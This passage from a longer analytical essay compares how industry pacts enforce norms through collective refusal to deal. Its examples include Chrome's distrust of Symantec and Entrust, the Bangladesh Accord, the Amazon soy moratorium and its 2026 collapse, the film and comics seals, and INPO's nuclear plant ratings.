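- From December 1, 2017, Chrome would not trust new certificates from Symantec's old systems.
- From about April 17, 2018, it would reject those issued before June 2016.
- From about October 23, 2018, it would reject nearly all the rest.

The process took 19 months from the first proposal. The plan would have let Symantec keep selling certificates, with another company issuing them on separate systems. Symantec chose DigiCert for that role and then sold it the whole certificate business for $950 million in cash and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert, according to Symantec.

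DigiNotar had no such grace period. Mozilla removed it within days after the google.com certificate appeared. Virus Bulletin's *Diginotar declared bankrupt* (2011) reports that a Dutch court declared the company bankrupt on September 20, 2011. DigiNotar's case differed in the company's size and because attackers were already using its false certificates.

Comodo is a better comparison. An intruder broke into this larger certificate authority in March 2011 and left the same signature that investigators later found at DigiNotar. Mozilla blocked only Comodo's false certificates, because the company had contained the problem and reported it immediately. Some readers suspected that Comodo was too big to remove. Others replied that punishing a company that had come forward would encourage other companies to hide their break-ins. It is hard to tell how much each consideration influenced Mozilla,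 but the second is a good reason to make the penalty depend on disclosure.

Browser makers can now cut off an authority more gently, by rejecting only certificates issued after a set date and trusting older ones until they expire. In 2011 this was risky, because an intruder with enough access could forge the date inside a certificate. Browsers can now rely on a signed timestamp from a public log, which is much harder to fake. For Entrust, Chrome's cutoff came at the end of November 11, 2024, about four and a half months after the announcement. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced the same treatment for two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, with two months' notice before the cutoff of July 31, 2025.

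Google has also begun to set some penalties in advance. Since June 2026, an authority that breaks the rule against using its website-certificate system for other purposes has faced a cutoff 90 days after Google detects the breach. Authorities can predict the penalty for that breach, which they can't do under Google's general test.

### Announcing the refusal and readmitting the company

Customers need notice so that they can switch suppliers. Mozilla set its cutoff for Entrust at November 30, 2024, nearly three weeks after Chrome's. A member of Mozilla's mailing list objected that a site owner might find that a certificate worked in one browser and not realize that another would reject it.

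Mozilla had faced the same choice over Symantec. Gerv (2017), writing for Mozilla, explained that if Mozilla set an earlier date than Google's, it would be the first to risk breaking sites. Unless Mozilla decided otherwise, it would accept Google's as a "consensus date". A common date is easier for customers, but it makes separate decisions look more like an agreement. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* credits the outcome to a consensus across browsers.

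In the eMudhra case, Google and Mozilla blocked the eight certificates within hours of the report on October 17, 2026, but did not publicly confirm the compromise until October 20. Apple blocked the certificates on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20. An earlier announcement could have prompted attackers to guess the keys while some users were still exposed.

The terms for readmitting Entrust were fairly clear. Wilson asked for a candid account of the failures, a credible plan and commitments that outsiders could measure. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), said the company was committed to improvement. Meanwhile, it arranged to vet customers for another authority, SSL.com, which would issue the certificates and be responsible for any errors. In January 2025, Entrust (2025) announced that it had sold its public certificate business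 to Sectigo. By September, Sectigo (2025) had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system.

DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust all left the certificate business instead of winning back trust. A website needs a working certificate at all times, so its owner will not wait while a supplier reforms. A buyer can't count on inheriting the company's trusted status either, because Google tells certificate authorities not to assume that trust passes with a sale. When customers leave this quickly, the prospect of readmission gives a company little reason to reform after being refused, so most of the incentive has to come earlier, from the threat of refusal.

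### Tanker inspections without a verdict

Oil companies hire many of the tankers that carry their cargo, and a spill from a hired ship can still damage the company that chose it. Since 1993 they have shared inspection reports through the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE), run by their trade body, the Oil Companies International Marine Forum. Sharing reports reduces repeated inspections of the same ship for the same faults.

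An accredited inspector boards the ship and works through a standard set of questions. The ship's operator can comment on the findings before other companies see them. Each charterer (a company that hires a ship) reads the report and decides for itself whether the ship is good enough for the voyage. The forum doesn't pass or fail the ship, so one charterer may accept a ship that another turns down. An operator that fixes the faults can ask for a new inspection.

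This avoids the argument over a common verdict but makes the refusals hard to check. Only companies and authorities with access to the programme can read the reports, so the public can't tell whether a charterer rejected a ship over its safety or its price. A charterer that badly needs a ship can also overlook a fault without the embarrassment of contradicting a published verdict.

### Arbitration among diamond dealers

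Diamond dealers leave the verdict to a private court. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes the system, focusing on the Diamond Dealers Club in New York. Members promise to bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators, who are dealers themselves, instead of going to court. The club first tries to get the two sides to settle. If they can't, a panel hears the case in private, and the loser can appeal to a second panel.

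The club keeps the case secret if the loser pays. Otherwise, it posts the dealer's name in the clubroom, and diamond exchanges in other countries post it too. A dealer who still refuses to pay faces expulsion. The posted names closely resemble the record of unpaid judgments that Milgrom and colleagues modeled, and a dealer can clear his name by paying.

Secrecy protects dealers who make an honest mistake and put it right. It can also protect one who cheats repeatedly and pays whenever he is caught, though gossip may still reach his partners. This system would also be harder to use for a safety pact, because a cheated dealer has every reason to bring a complaint, while the people endangered by an unsafe product may not belong to the club or even know about the danger.

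### How the three compare

| | Browser makers | Oil companies | Diamond dealers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Each browser maker | Each charterer | A panel of fellow dealers |
| How fast | Hours or days in an emergency; otherwise months | Whenever someone offers the ship for hire | After attempts to settle and a hearing |
| Appeal | No outside tribunal; the authority can apply again | No joint appeal; the operator can comment or seek a new inspection | A second panel; courts step in only on narrow grounds |
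| Large and small firms | A large authority is harder to remove quickly | An owner with many ships can offer another one | Both face expulsion, but an established name is worth more |

Size protects a company most when the firm deciding whether to cut it off has customers who depend on it. Google could not have cut off Symantec overnight without breaking a large part of the web for Chrome's users. Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, whose removal would disturb far fewer sites, had two months. Their breaches differed from Symantec's, so the difference in time does not measure favoritism, but a large authority could reasonably expect more time. Browser makers can reduce this advantage by rejecting only a large authority's new certificates, which does not break the sites that already rely on it.

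## Buyers' pacts on factory safety and deforestation

Unlike a browser maker that rejects a certificate authority, clothing brands and soy traders that refuse a supplier have to turn away goods they could sell. Two of the buyers' pacts still lasted for years, one covering garment factories in Bangladesh and the other soy farms in the Brazilian Amazon.

### A contract that unions could enforce

On April 24, 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had opened in the building the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. Auditors had visited some of the factories for Western buyers but had not checked whether the building was sound.

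Within weeks, H&M, Inditex, Primark and other clothing companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers.

Under the Accord, a five-year contract, each brand agreed to disclose its Bangladeshi suppliers, make them accept inspections and contribute up to $500,000 a year to the Accord's costs. It also agreed to negotiate terms that would let a factory afford its repairs, through better prices, loans or direct payments. For the first two years, each brand also had to maintain its orders from its main suppliers as long as the business remained viable. Without this requirement, a brand could have responded to a bad inspection by moving its orders to another country, which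 would have left the workers without jobs and the building without repairs.

Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the Accord, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. A union that thought a brand was neglecting its duties could complain to the committee. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

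This gave the Accord a way to discipline members that most pacts lack. Usually only the other firms can punish a signatory that keeps dealing with the target, and they may be tempted by the same cheap supplier. The unions didn't face that temptation because they bought nothing from suppliers. Unlike a soy trader, a brand also couldn't escape its duties by resigning when they became expensive.

### How a factory lost its buyers

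Engineers working for the Accord inspected the factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards. Each factory then had to agree on a repair plan with deadlines. The Accord published each factory's inspection report and repair plan on its website and updated them as the work went on, so anyone could see which factories were late on which repairs. The oil companies' tanker reports, by contrast, stay within the industry.

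A factory that refused to cooperate or fell too far behind went through three stages. It first received a notice and had to discuss the problem with the brands that bought from it. If that failed, it received a warning. At the last stage, every signatory had to refuse to do business with it, including brands that had never bought from it. The factory then had to look for customers that hadn't signed.

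By the time the first Accord ended in 2018, factories had repaired about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, and the figure later passed 90%. By the end of 2018, the Accord had cut off more than 100 factories, or at least 6% of those it covered. Most of the others had missed some of their deadlines. If the Accord had cut off every late factory, its members would have lost most of their suppliers in the country, so it reserved termination for the worst cases and used the earlier stages to press the rest to finish their repairs.

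The Accord's engineers did not at first inspect boilers. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory that supplied Accord brands, and killed 13 people. A factory could be well advanced with its repair plan and still have a serious hazard that the plan did not cover. The brands and unions later added boilers to the program.

Some large North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead of joining the Accord. Unions were not parties to the Alliance agreement and had no comparable right to take its members to arbitration. The Alliance still ran its own inspections, and it had suspended 178 factories by the time it closed at the end of 2018. Two large groups of buyers were therefore refusing unsafe factories at the same time, which left those factories with fewer customers to turn to.

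### Two brands in arbitration

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not done enough to make the repairs affordable. The brands' names stayed confidential.

The arbitrators ruled in 2017 that the cases could go ahead, and both brands settled before a final award. The terms of the first settlement are secret. In the second, which the unions announced in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers in global supply chains.

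The settlements showed that breaking the Accord could cost a brand money. But neither case reached an award, so the arbitrators never decided how much of a factory's repair bill a brand has to cover. The secrecy also weakened the deterrent, because customers could not tell which two companies the unions had accused.

### Evidence on safety and working conditions

The repair figures are good evidence that the buildings became safer. Factories replaced lockable gates, installed fire doors and strengthened columns, and engineers checked the work. It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway, because after Rana Plaza the government also came under pressure to inspect factories, and owners had seen how a collapse could hurt their trade. The garment industry had no second collapse on that scale in the following decade, but such disasters are too rare for their absence to prove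 much.

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used labor force surveys to compare garment workers with workers in other industries before and after the 2013 Rana Plaza collapse. They found a large improvement in garment workers' conditions. Their estimate covers the whole response to the collapse, including the Accord, the Alliance and a rise in the minimum wage for garment workers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of buyers' threat to refuse to deal.

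An experiment with the Alliance comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement by buyers. Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but many factories had one only on paper. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, randomly chose which of 84 factories the Alliance would push to comply first. Those factories obeyed the law more fully, and some measures of safety improved slightly, without signs of harm to the business. Better-managed factories accounted for most of the gains. The experiment tested enforcement of only one rule, and because all 84 factories supplied Alliance members, it could not show what would happen in factories without such buyers.

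### The factory owners' objections

Owners complained that foreign companies and unions had set expensive rules without giving them a seat on the committee. Repairs could cost a factory hundreds of thousands of dollars. The brands had promised to make them affordable but kept bargaining for lower prices. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) found that the prices brands paid to Bangladeshi suppliers had fallen by 13% since Rana Plaza. A brand's safety staff could therefore demand that an owner install a new sprinkler system while its purchasing staff demanded a discount.

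The complaint about prices is strong. It shows that the brands had shifted much of the cost of their pact to the suppliers, though not that the repairs were unnecessary. The arbitration cases were partly about the same failure, so the unions and the owners shared this grievance.

The owners could also go to court. Smart Jeans, a factory that the Accord had cut off, challenged the decision in Bangladesh, and the High Court ordered the Accord to close its operations in the country. The brands and unions appealed, and negotiated with the manufacturers' association while the appeal dragged on. In May 2019 the Supreme Court let the Accord continue for 281 working days under a deal with the association.

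On June 1, 2020, the new RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over the inspections and staff. Factory owners now share its board with brands and unions. This answers the complaint that owners had no say, but it also gives the companies under inspection a part in running the inspections.

Brands and unions kept their own contract alongside the council. A second Accord had replaced the first in 2018, and in September 2021 the brands and unions signed the International Accord, which preserved arbitration and allowed the program to expand to other countries. An agreement for Pakistan followed in 2023. The current International Accord took effect on November 1, 2023. It runs for three years and renews automatically for three more. The fixed terms have given brands several chances to leave the pact, but also to renegotiate it.

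### Blocking a soy farm

The soy traders had no such contract. They renewed their original two-year promise every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely.

At first the rule covered land cleared after July 24, 2006. The members later moved the cutoff to July 22, 2008, to match a date in the Forest Code that Brazil adopted in 2012. The change made the private rule easier to reconcile with public law, but it also exempted land cleared between the two dates.

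A working group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies ran the yearly checks against satellite records and the government's property registry. It concentrated on municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy and made some site visits. Farms that had broken the rule went on an annual list, which traders had to check before buying.

Few farmers took the risk of losing the buyers of about 90% of the region's soy. In its first decade or so, the working group found 64,316 hectares of soy in violation, about 1.4% of the soy grown in the Amazon biome. The share has since grown, and Dialogue Earth's *Could end of soy pact lead to Amazon deforestation surge?* reports that 3.4% of the region's production fell outside the rules.

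Gibbs and colleagues (2015) found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30% of the growth in Amazon soy came from newly cleared forest in the two years before the pact. By 2014 the share was about 1%. Soy kept spreading, but onto land that farmers or ranchers had cleared earlier. Rausch and colleagues estimate that between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of such land were available, which made the rule much easier to obey.

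Gibbs and colleagues also found a gap in the pact. In Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, traders had excluded 115 properties for violating it, while forest was cleared illegally on more than 600 soy properties during the same period. Most of the difference comes from the members' rule, which prohibited only planting soy on newly cleared land. If an owner cleared forest for cattle and kept growing soy in the old fields, the government could punish the clearing, but the traders would still buy the beans.

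Farmers obeyed this narrow rule better than they obeyed the law. But a trader could truthfully report that its soy met the rule even if the farm that grew it was clearing forest elsewhere on its land. The two figures therefore measure compliance with different rules, and the gap between them isn't a count of violations that the monitors missed.

### Estimating how much forest the pact saved

Deforestation in the monitored municipalities fell by 69% between 2009 and 2022 while the area planted with soy grew by 344%, according to figures from Brazil's space research institute in TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*. These figures, which defenders of the pact often quote, do not isolate its effect, because deforestation had begun to fall before 2006 and the government was also extending protected areas and punishing illegal clearing more often.

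Rausch and colleagues base their figures on an estimate that separates the pact's effect from these other causes with a method called triple differences. The method relies on two limits in the pact's scope. The pact applied to the Amazon biome but not to the Cerrado, the savanna next to it, and it mattered most on land where soy could grow. Many government policies applied throughout the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that includes part of the Cerrado, whether or not the land could grow soy.

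The researchers laid a grid over the region, with points two kilometers apart, and used satellite data from 2002 to 2016 to see when each forested point lost its trees. Their main analysis used 279,360 points in the Legal Amazon. Let A and C stand for the Amazon and the Cerrado, let s and n stand for land that is suitable and not suitable for soy, and let Δ be the change in the yearly deforestation rate after 2006. Leaving out the adjustments for other influences, the effect of the pact is

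(Δ in A,s − Δ in C,s) − (Δ in A,n − Δ in C,n)

The first bracket compares soy land on the two sides of the boundary, which removes the effect of soy prices shared by both sides. The second makes the same comparison on land where soy grows poorly. Subtracting the second from the first removes anything that affected the whole Amazon biome, such as closer attention from the environmental police.

The pact reduced deforestation by an estimated 0.66 ± 0.32 percentage points a year. Over its first decade, from 2006 to 2016, that amounts to 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometers of forest, or 35 ± 16% less deforestation on soy-suitable land than there would have been without the pact. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, so the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 9,000 to 27,000 square kilometers.

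The yearly rate of clearing on the Amazon's soy-suitable land fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2002 and 2016. Even by the central estimate, the pact accounts for only about a quarter of that decline.

The method assumes that no other change affected soy land in the Amazon at the same time without also affecting the comparison areas. Nobody can prove this, but deforestation followed similar trends in both sets of areas before 2006. The pact also had a detectable effect only where the working group monitored soy or farms were in the property registry, which is where one would expect it to work. It cut the yearly deforestation rate by about 1.1 percentage points in places with either monitoring or registration, and by about 1.5 points in places with both. Registration had no detectable effect where the pact was not in force.

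This fits the deterrence inequality set out earlier, in which a threatened refusal deters little if the signatories are unlikely to detect the breach. However, the monitors chose areas with a lot of soy, so some of the difference could come from the areas themselves. The result also means that the traders depended for much of their success on the state, which had paid for the satellite records and built the registry.

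A refusal to buy can also shift the harm elsewhere. The researchers found no sign that clearing had moved to the nearby Cerrado or to cattle pasture within the Amazon, but their method could not rule out effects farther away. Rausch and colleagues acknowledge evidence that some of the pressure moved to other regions such as the Cerrado. Luciana Gatti, a scientist at the space research institute, told Dialogue Earth that the pact had changed how people cleared forest more than it had stopped them, because ranchers cleared land that farmers later used for soy. The pact barred soy from such land if it was cleared after 2008, so her objection is mainly about how well the traders enforced it.

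Farm groups went further and told Brazil's Supreme Court that the pact had not reduced deforestation at all. According to Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026), they relied on a paper by the Brazilian Institute of Competition and Innovation, whose methods other specialists disputed. The triple comparison is hard to reconcile with their claim because its range of uncertainty, though wide, stays well above zero.

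### What the farmers had to complain about

Farmers objected that the traders penalized them for clearing land that the Forest Code let them clear. The pact was effective because it covered so much of the trade, but that also made it resemble a law that nobody had voted for.

The pact placed little burden on the average farmer. Rausch and colleagues estimate that farmers could have expanded soy in the Amazon by 1.7 million hectares, nearly 20% of the area planted in 2024, on their own farms without breaking the pact. Existing soy farms had only about 60,000 hectares of forest that they could still legally clear.

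But averages don't reflect the position of a farmer whose only spare land was forest in 2008. Rausch and colleagues count about 739,000 hectares of soy-suitable land that owners had cleared legally after the cutoff, equal to roughly 8% of the soy area. Its owners couldn't sell soy grown there to the main traders, though most of the land is on properties that don't currently grow soy. Justice Dias Toffoli of the Supreme Court similarly argued that the pact hurt small and medium producers but not large ones.

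The pact's members could have met this complaint by paying owners to keep forest they had a right to clear. They could also have given farmers' associations a formal share in the decisions, like the one Bangladeshi factory owners eventually obtained. The first option would have cost the traders money, and the second would have reduced their control and could have weakened the rule. The farmers got neither concession and took their case to politicians who could change the terms on which the traders did business.

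### The cartel case and the tax law

Mato Grosso acted first, passing a law in 2024 that denied tax benefits and public land to companies that took part in agreements like the soy pact. The Supreme Court order *ADI 7774 MC / MT* (STF, 2025) reproduces the text. According to *Inicial ADI 7774* (2025), the petition against the law, its declared aim was to end the pact. The petition quotes the law's sponsor, the state deputy Paulo Araújo, who wanted participating companies to face "legal consequences" and hoped to make room for others that respected Brazilian law.

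Four political parties asked the Supreme Court to strike the law down. Justice Flávio Dino suspended it in December 2024, but in April 2025 he let it take effect from January 1, 2026 (*No STF, Toffoli vota contra suspensão de processos sobre moratória da soja*, 2026), which gave the traders about eight months' notice.

Meanwhile, the pact came under attack as a cartel. On August 18, 2025, the investigative branch of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against the traders' association Abiove, the grain exporters' association Anec and some 30 companies. It ordered the working group to stop collecting and sharing commercial information on soy, stop its audits and take its documents off the internet. The companies faced fines of 0.1% to 20% of a year's turnover if they lost.

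The order targeted the traders' shared list of farms. Each trader could still have refused to buy from a farm, but it would have needed its own evidence and could not have known whether the others were refusing the same farm. Because the pact worked only where someone was monitoring, the order would have come close to banning it.

A week later a federal judge suspended the competition authority's order as "disproportionate and premature", according to AFP's *Brazil court restores Amazon-protecting soy moratorium* (2025). On September 30 the authority's tribunal upheld the order but postponed it to January 1, 2026 (CADE, 2025). In November, Dino froze every court and competition case about the pact until the Supreme Court could rule. The order was therefore not in force when the new year began, although the tax law was.

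### The traders leave

Accounts differ on the date of the exit. On Monday, January 5, 2026, the governor of Mato Grosso announced that Abiove had told the state that it and major traders were leaving. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026) reports that Abiove and about two-thirds of the companies had already disappeared from the pact's website that day. Abiove's *Nota à Imprensa* (2026) said only that the association had begun talks to withdraw.

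The planned departures from Brazil's soy moratorium were announced on January 5, 2026. Estado de Minas' *Agro vê pá de cal na Moratória da Soja* (2026) dates the announcement to Monday the 26th, but Best (2026) had already covered it on January 6 in *Traders look to leave Brazil soy moratorium*. The later date may be a mistake or refer to a later step. The departures took longer. Anec was still a member in early January, according to Brasil 247's *Processadoras de soja deixam acordo sobre desmatamento na Amazônia* (2026). On February 2, Greenpeace's *Comunicado conjunto de organizações da sociedade civil sobre a Moratória da Soja* (2026) listed 15 companies that had left. By July, the pact's website named no companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

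Abiove said that any trader could stay in the pact if it gave up the tax benefits, but none did. A preliminary state audit found that companies in the pact received at least R$4.7 billion in tax benefits from Mato Grosso between 2019 and 2024, or nearly R$800 million a year, according to Veja's *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões* (2026). Bunge received R$1.56 billion and ADM R$1.31 billion.

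A trader that stayed in the pact would also have competed against companies that had kept their tax benefits and could buy from any farm. Each departure made staying more expensive for the remaining traders and reduced the good they could do. Aprosoja-MT, the Mato Grosso farmers' association, set up its own monitoring, according to Brasil 247. It planned to collect evidence on companies that still applied the pact's conditions and ask the state to suspend their tax benefits.

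### A victory in court without signatories

On August 12, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for both sides. It upheld the laws of Mato Grosso and of Rondônia, a neighboring state with a similar rule, reasoning that states may attach conditions to tax benefits. Only the court's president, Edson Fachin, disagreed, arguing that a state may not use its tax system to penalize companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires.

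The court also declared the pact itself constitutional. Dino wrote that it was a proper use of private freedom and no offence against competition. Five justices joined him, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*, while Toffoli, Luiz Fux and André Mendonça thought the competition authority should decide the question. Toffoli said he considered the pact a cartel but had no jurisdiction to decide.

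The two halves of the ruling are legally consistent, since a company may have a right to do something without a right to a tax break while doing it. In practice, the second half undid much of the first. AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) quotes Angela Barbarulo of Greenpeace Brazil, who saw an "apparent contradiction" between the two halves. Abiove welcomed the end of the legal uncertainty but spoke of the pact in the past tense.

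The ruling obliged the competition authority to drop its case. Its investigative branch had done so by August 21, according to MLex's *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026), and the tribunal dismissed the proceeding in September. Aprosoja-MT argued that some of the traders' conduct could still be investigated separately. On October 7 the tribunal rejected this argument because it considered the separate investigation to be the same case, made the dismissal final and fined the association R$250,000 for trying to delay it, according to Lefosse Advogados.

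### Which of these ended the pact

The traders left the pact mainly because of the tax law. They had stayed when the cartel case opened, but left within days of losing their tax benefits. They also did not quickly return when the Supreme Court removed the cartel accusation but kept the tax laws. Their failure to return is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviving a pact takes far more coordination than staying in one.

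The cartel case still added to the pressure. Dino had frozen it, but nobody knew in January how the court would rule, and the possible fines were large. An official at the competition authority told Estado de Minas that a formal exit would help show that the conduct had stopped, which could reduce a penalty or allow a settlement. Leaving thus protected the traders from both pressures, and only their internal papers could show how much the fines influenced each company's decision.

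No law forced the companies out, as environmental groups stress, but the companies had joined partly to protect their business, and by 2026 membership had become a cost. Angry customers in Europe were one reason to stay, but China buys far more Brazilian soy and imposes fewer environmental conditions. A contract like the Accord's might have kept the traders in longer, because a partner could have sued those that left. But it would not have restored their tax benefits, and experience in Bangladesh suggests that a hostile state can force changes on a binding pact too.

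In June 2026 the Office of the United States Trade Representative cited Mato Grosso's law in a decision supporting a 25% tariff on Brazil, reasoning that punishing voluntary protection of forests gives Brazilian producers an unfair advantage. Rausch and colleagues, who describe the decision, see it as a sign that the pact's end will hurt Brazil's trade.

### Deforestation since the exit

Forecasts of the damage vary widely. Rausch and colleagues expect an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. They extended the earlier estimate of the pact's effect into the future, so their forecast is not separate evidence that the pact worked. Greenpeace and its partners cite a figure of up to 9.2 million hectares from The Nature Conservancy, another environmental group. That figure looks more like the total area at risk than a prediction, because it nearly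 matches the 9.1 million hectares of soy-suitable private forest that Rausch and colleagues say owners could still clear legally.

Aprosoja told the Supreme Court that deforestation fell by 38% in the first half of 2026 and argued that the alarm had been unfounded. Abiove replied that the fall confirmed the lasting benefits of the pact combined with public policy, according to TNOnline.

Six months of data provide little support for either argument. The forecast of 1.4 million hectares over ten years averages about 140,000 a year, and the total is roughly 17% of what the Brazilian Amazon lost over the past decade. Tougher government enforcement could easily hide an increase of that size. Landowners also need time to respond, since anyone who decided to clear forest after the January announcement would have to fell it and prepare the soil before planting soy. A better test would be to repeat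 the triple comparison and check whether clearing rises on the Amazon's soy land relative to the land around it, but that will take several more years of satellite images.

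## Pacts among distributors, insurers and plant operators

A few signatories to a pact can enforce a norm on a whole industry for as long as they control something that every producer needs. A film producer in 1940 who couldn't get into the leading cinemas had no comparable place to show a film, and a nuclear plant can't operate without insurance. By contrast, a farmer whom the soy traders turned away could still look for a smaller buyer.

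Two of the clearest examples, in film and comics, enforced moral rules unrelated to safety, and some of the work they suppressed was worth publishing. They still show how a gatekeeper's refusal works, because its force hardly depended on whether the rule was good.

### The cinemas behind the film seal

The big Hollywood studios adopted the Production Code in 1930. It restricted how films could treat sex, crime and religion, and banned romance between black and white characters. For four years the studios often ignored it, because a racy film made money for one studio while the scandal hurt all of them.

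In 1934 Catholic bishops organized the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films. The studios feared losing the business of the country's roughly twenty million Catholics, and they also feared government censorship. From July 1 the studios' trade association required every member's film to carry a seal from a new office under Joseph Breen, whose staff reviewed each script before shooting and then the finished film. A member that released a film without the seal faced a $25,000 fine.

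Producers feared losing the cinemas more than the fine, which was small next to the cost of a major film. Five studios owned or had a stake in only about 17% of American cinemas, but these included at least 70% of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people. New films opened in those first-run cinemas and earned much of their money there, so the 17% figure greatly understates the pact's coverage. The studios also gave up little by refusing unapproved films, because they had plenty of approved ones to show, many of them their own.

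In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* that the studios had broken antitrust law in the way they fixed ticket prices and rented out films. The case did not concern the seal, but it led the five studios that owned cinemas to give them up over the next decade. The newly independent cinema chains were losing their audience to television, which made films without a seal worth showing.

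United Artists, a distributor that owned no cinemas, tested this in 1953 by releasing *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction that Breen had refused to approve. Large chains booked it, and it earned several times its cost. Two years later the company released *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, without a seal, and that film also did well. The association relaxed its ban on showing drug use in 1956.

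The threat of censorship had also faded, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that the Constitution protects films as speech. In 1966 even MGM, a leading member, evaded the rule by releasing *Blow-Up* through a subsidiary after failing to get a seal for it. The association replaced the Code in 1968 with a rating system that informed audiences about a film's content instead of restricting it.

### The wholesalers behind the comics seal

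In the spring of 1954 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether crime and horror comics caused juvenile delinquency. That fall most comics publishers formed an association with a code and a reviewing office, the Comics Code Authority. Publishers sent their pages to the office before printing, and approved comics carried a seal on the cover.

Publishers reached newsstands and drugstores through wholesalers, and many wholesalers refused comics without the seal, although no law required it. Wholesalers lost little by refusing a comic, since it sold for ten cents and there were plenty of others to fill the rack. But a publisher that wholesalers wouldn't carry lost nearly all its readers.

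EC Comics, known for its horror titles, suffered most visibly. Its owner, William Gaines, dropped horror and started a milder line without the seal, but wholesalers returned unopened bundles. Gaines then joined the association. In 1956, by EC's account, the reviewer objected to a story about prejudice because its hero, an astronaut, was black. EC printed the story unchanged and soon stopped publishing comic books. It kept *Mad*, which was outside the Code because EC had already turned it into a magazine.

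The number of comics titles fell from about 650 in 1954 to about 250 in 1956, and several publishers closed. The Code can't account for all of this, because television was drawing away readers and some publishers were already in trouble.

Dell, the largest publisher, never joined. Parents already trusted its Disney comics, and wholesalers kept carrying them. The wholesalers evidently cared more about avoiding complaints than about the seal. King Comics, which lacked Dell's reputation, had less freedom. When it launched in 1966 with no seal on its first issues, several distributors refused to carry them, and King soon applied for one.

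The system had less power over popular comics, because a wholesaler could do without a small publisher's titles more easily than without Spider-Man. In 1971, at the request of a federal health official, Marvel wrote a Spider-Man story warning against drugs, but the Code did not allow comics to depict drugs at all. Marvel published the three issues without the seal, they sold well, and the association changed the rule that year.

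Specialist comic shops did more lasting damage to the pact. From the 1970s they bought through their own distributors, which did not require the Comics Code seal, and many of the shops' customers were adults. Marvel left the Code in 2001. DC and Archie, the last big publishers to use it, dropped it in January 2011, when a refusal by the old wholesalers to carry their comics would hardly have mattered.

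### Inspecting one another's reactors

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years. By around 2010, about a third were permanent staff and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers from other companies who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on the report. A peer who runs a control room elsewhere knows what a well-run one looks like and takes lessons from the inspection back to their own plant.

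The team's findings lead to a rating, which in the 1980s ranged from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but its president has shown them to the companies' chief executives at their annual meeting, so an executive whose plant scored badly was among peers who knew about the score and had reason to care.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits this system with much of the improvement in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the bill for a major accident. In 1988 Congress raised each owner's maximum share from $5 million to $63 million per reactor.

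The owners also insure one another through a mutual insurer they set up in 1980, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants. NEIL has made INPO membership a condition of insurance and used INPO's ratings in setting premiums, so a bad inspection can raise a company's premiums even if it hasn't had an accident.

### The Peach Bottom case

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors noticed declining standards at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. A year later they gave it the lowest rating, 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive, James Everett, and met him privately. The rating improved slightly to 4 in late 1986.

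On March 31, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The company had hired engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They complained to management without success, then reported the sleeping to the NRC.

Pate described the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC. Witnesses had told the company's investigators that operators played video games and had rubber-band fights, and that everyone in the control room was once asleep. In September 1987, the chief operating officer had told Pate that an outside consultant attributed the problems only to the plant. The next day, the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems started at head office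 and that the company had known the firm's view for weeks.

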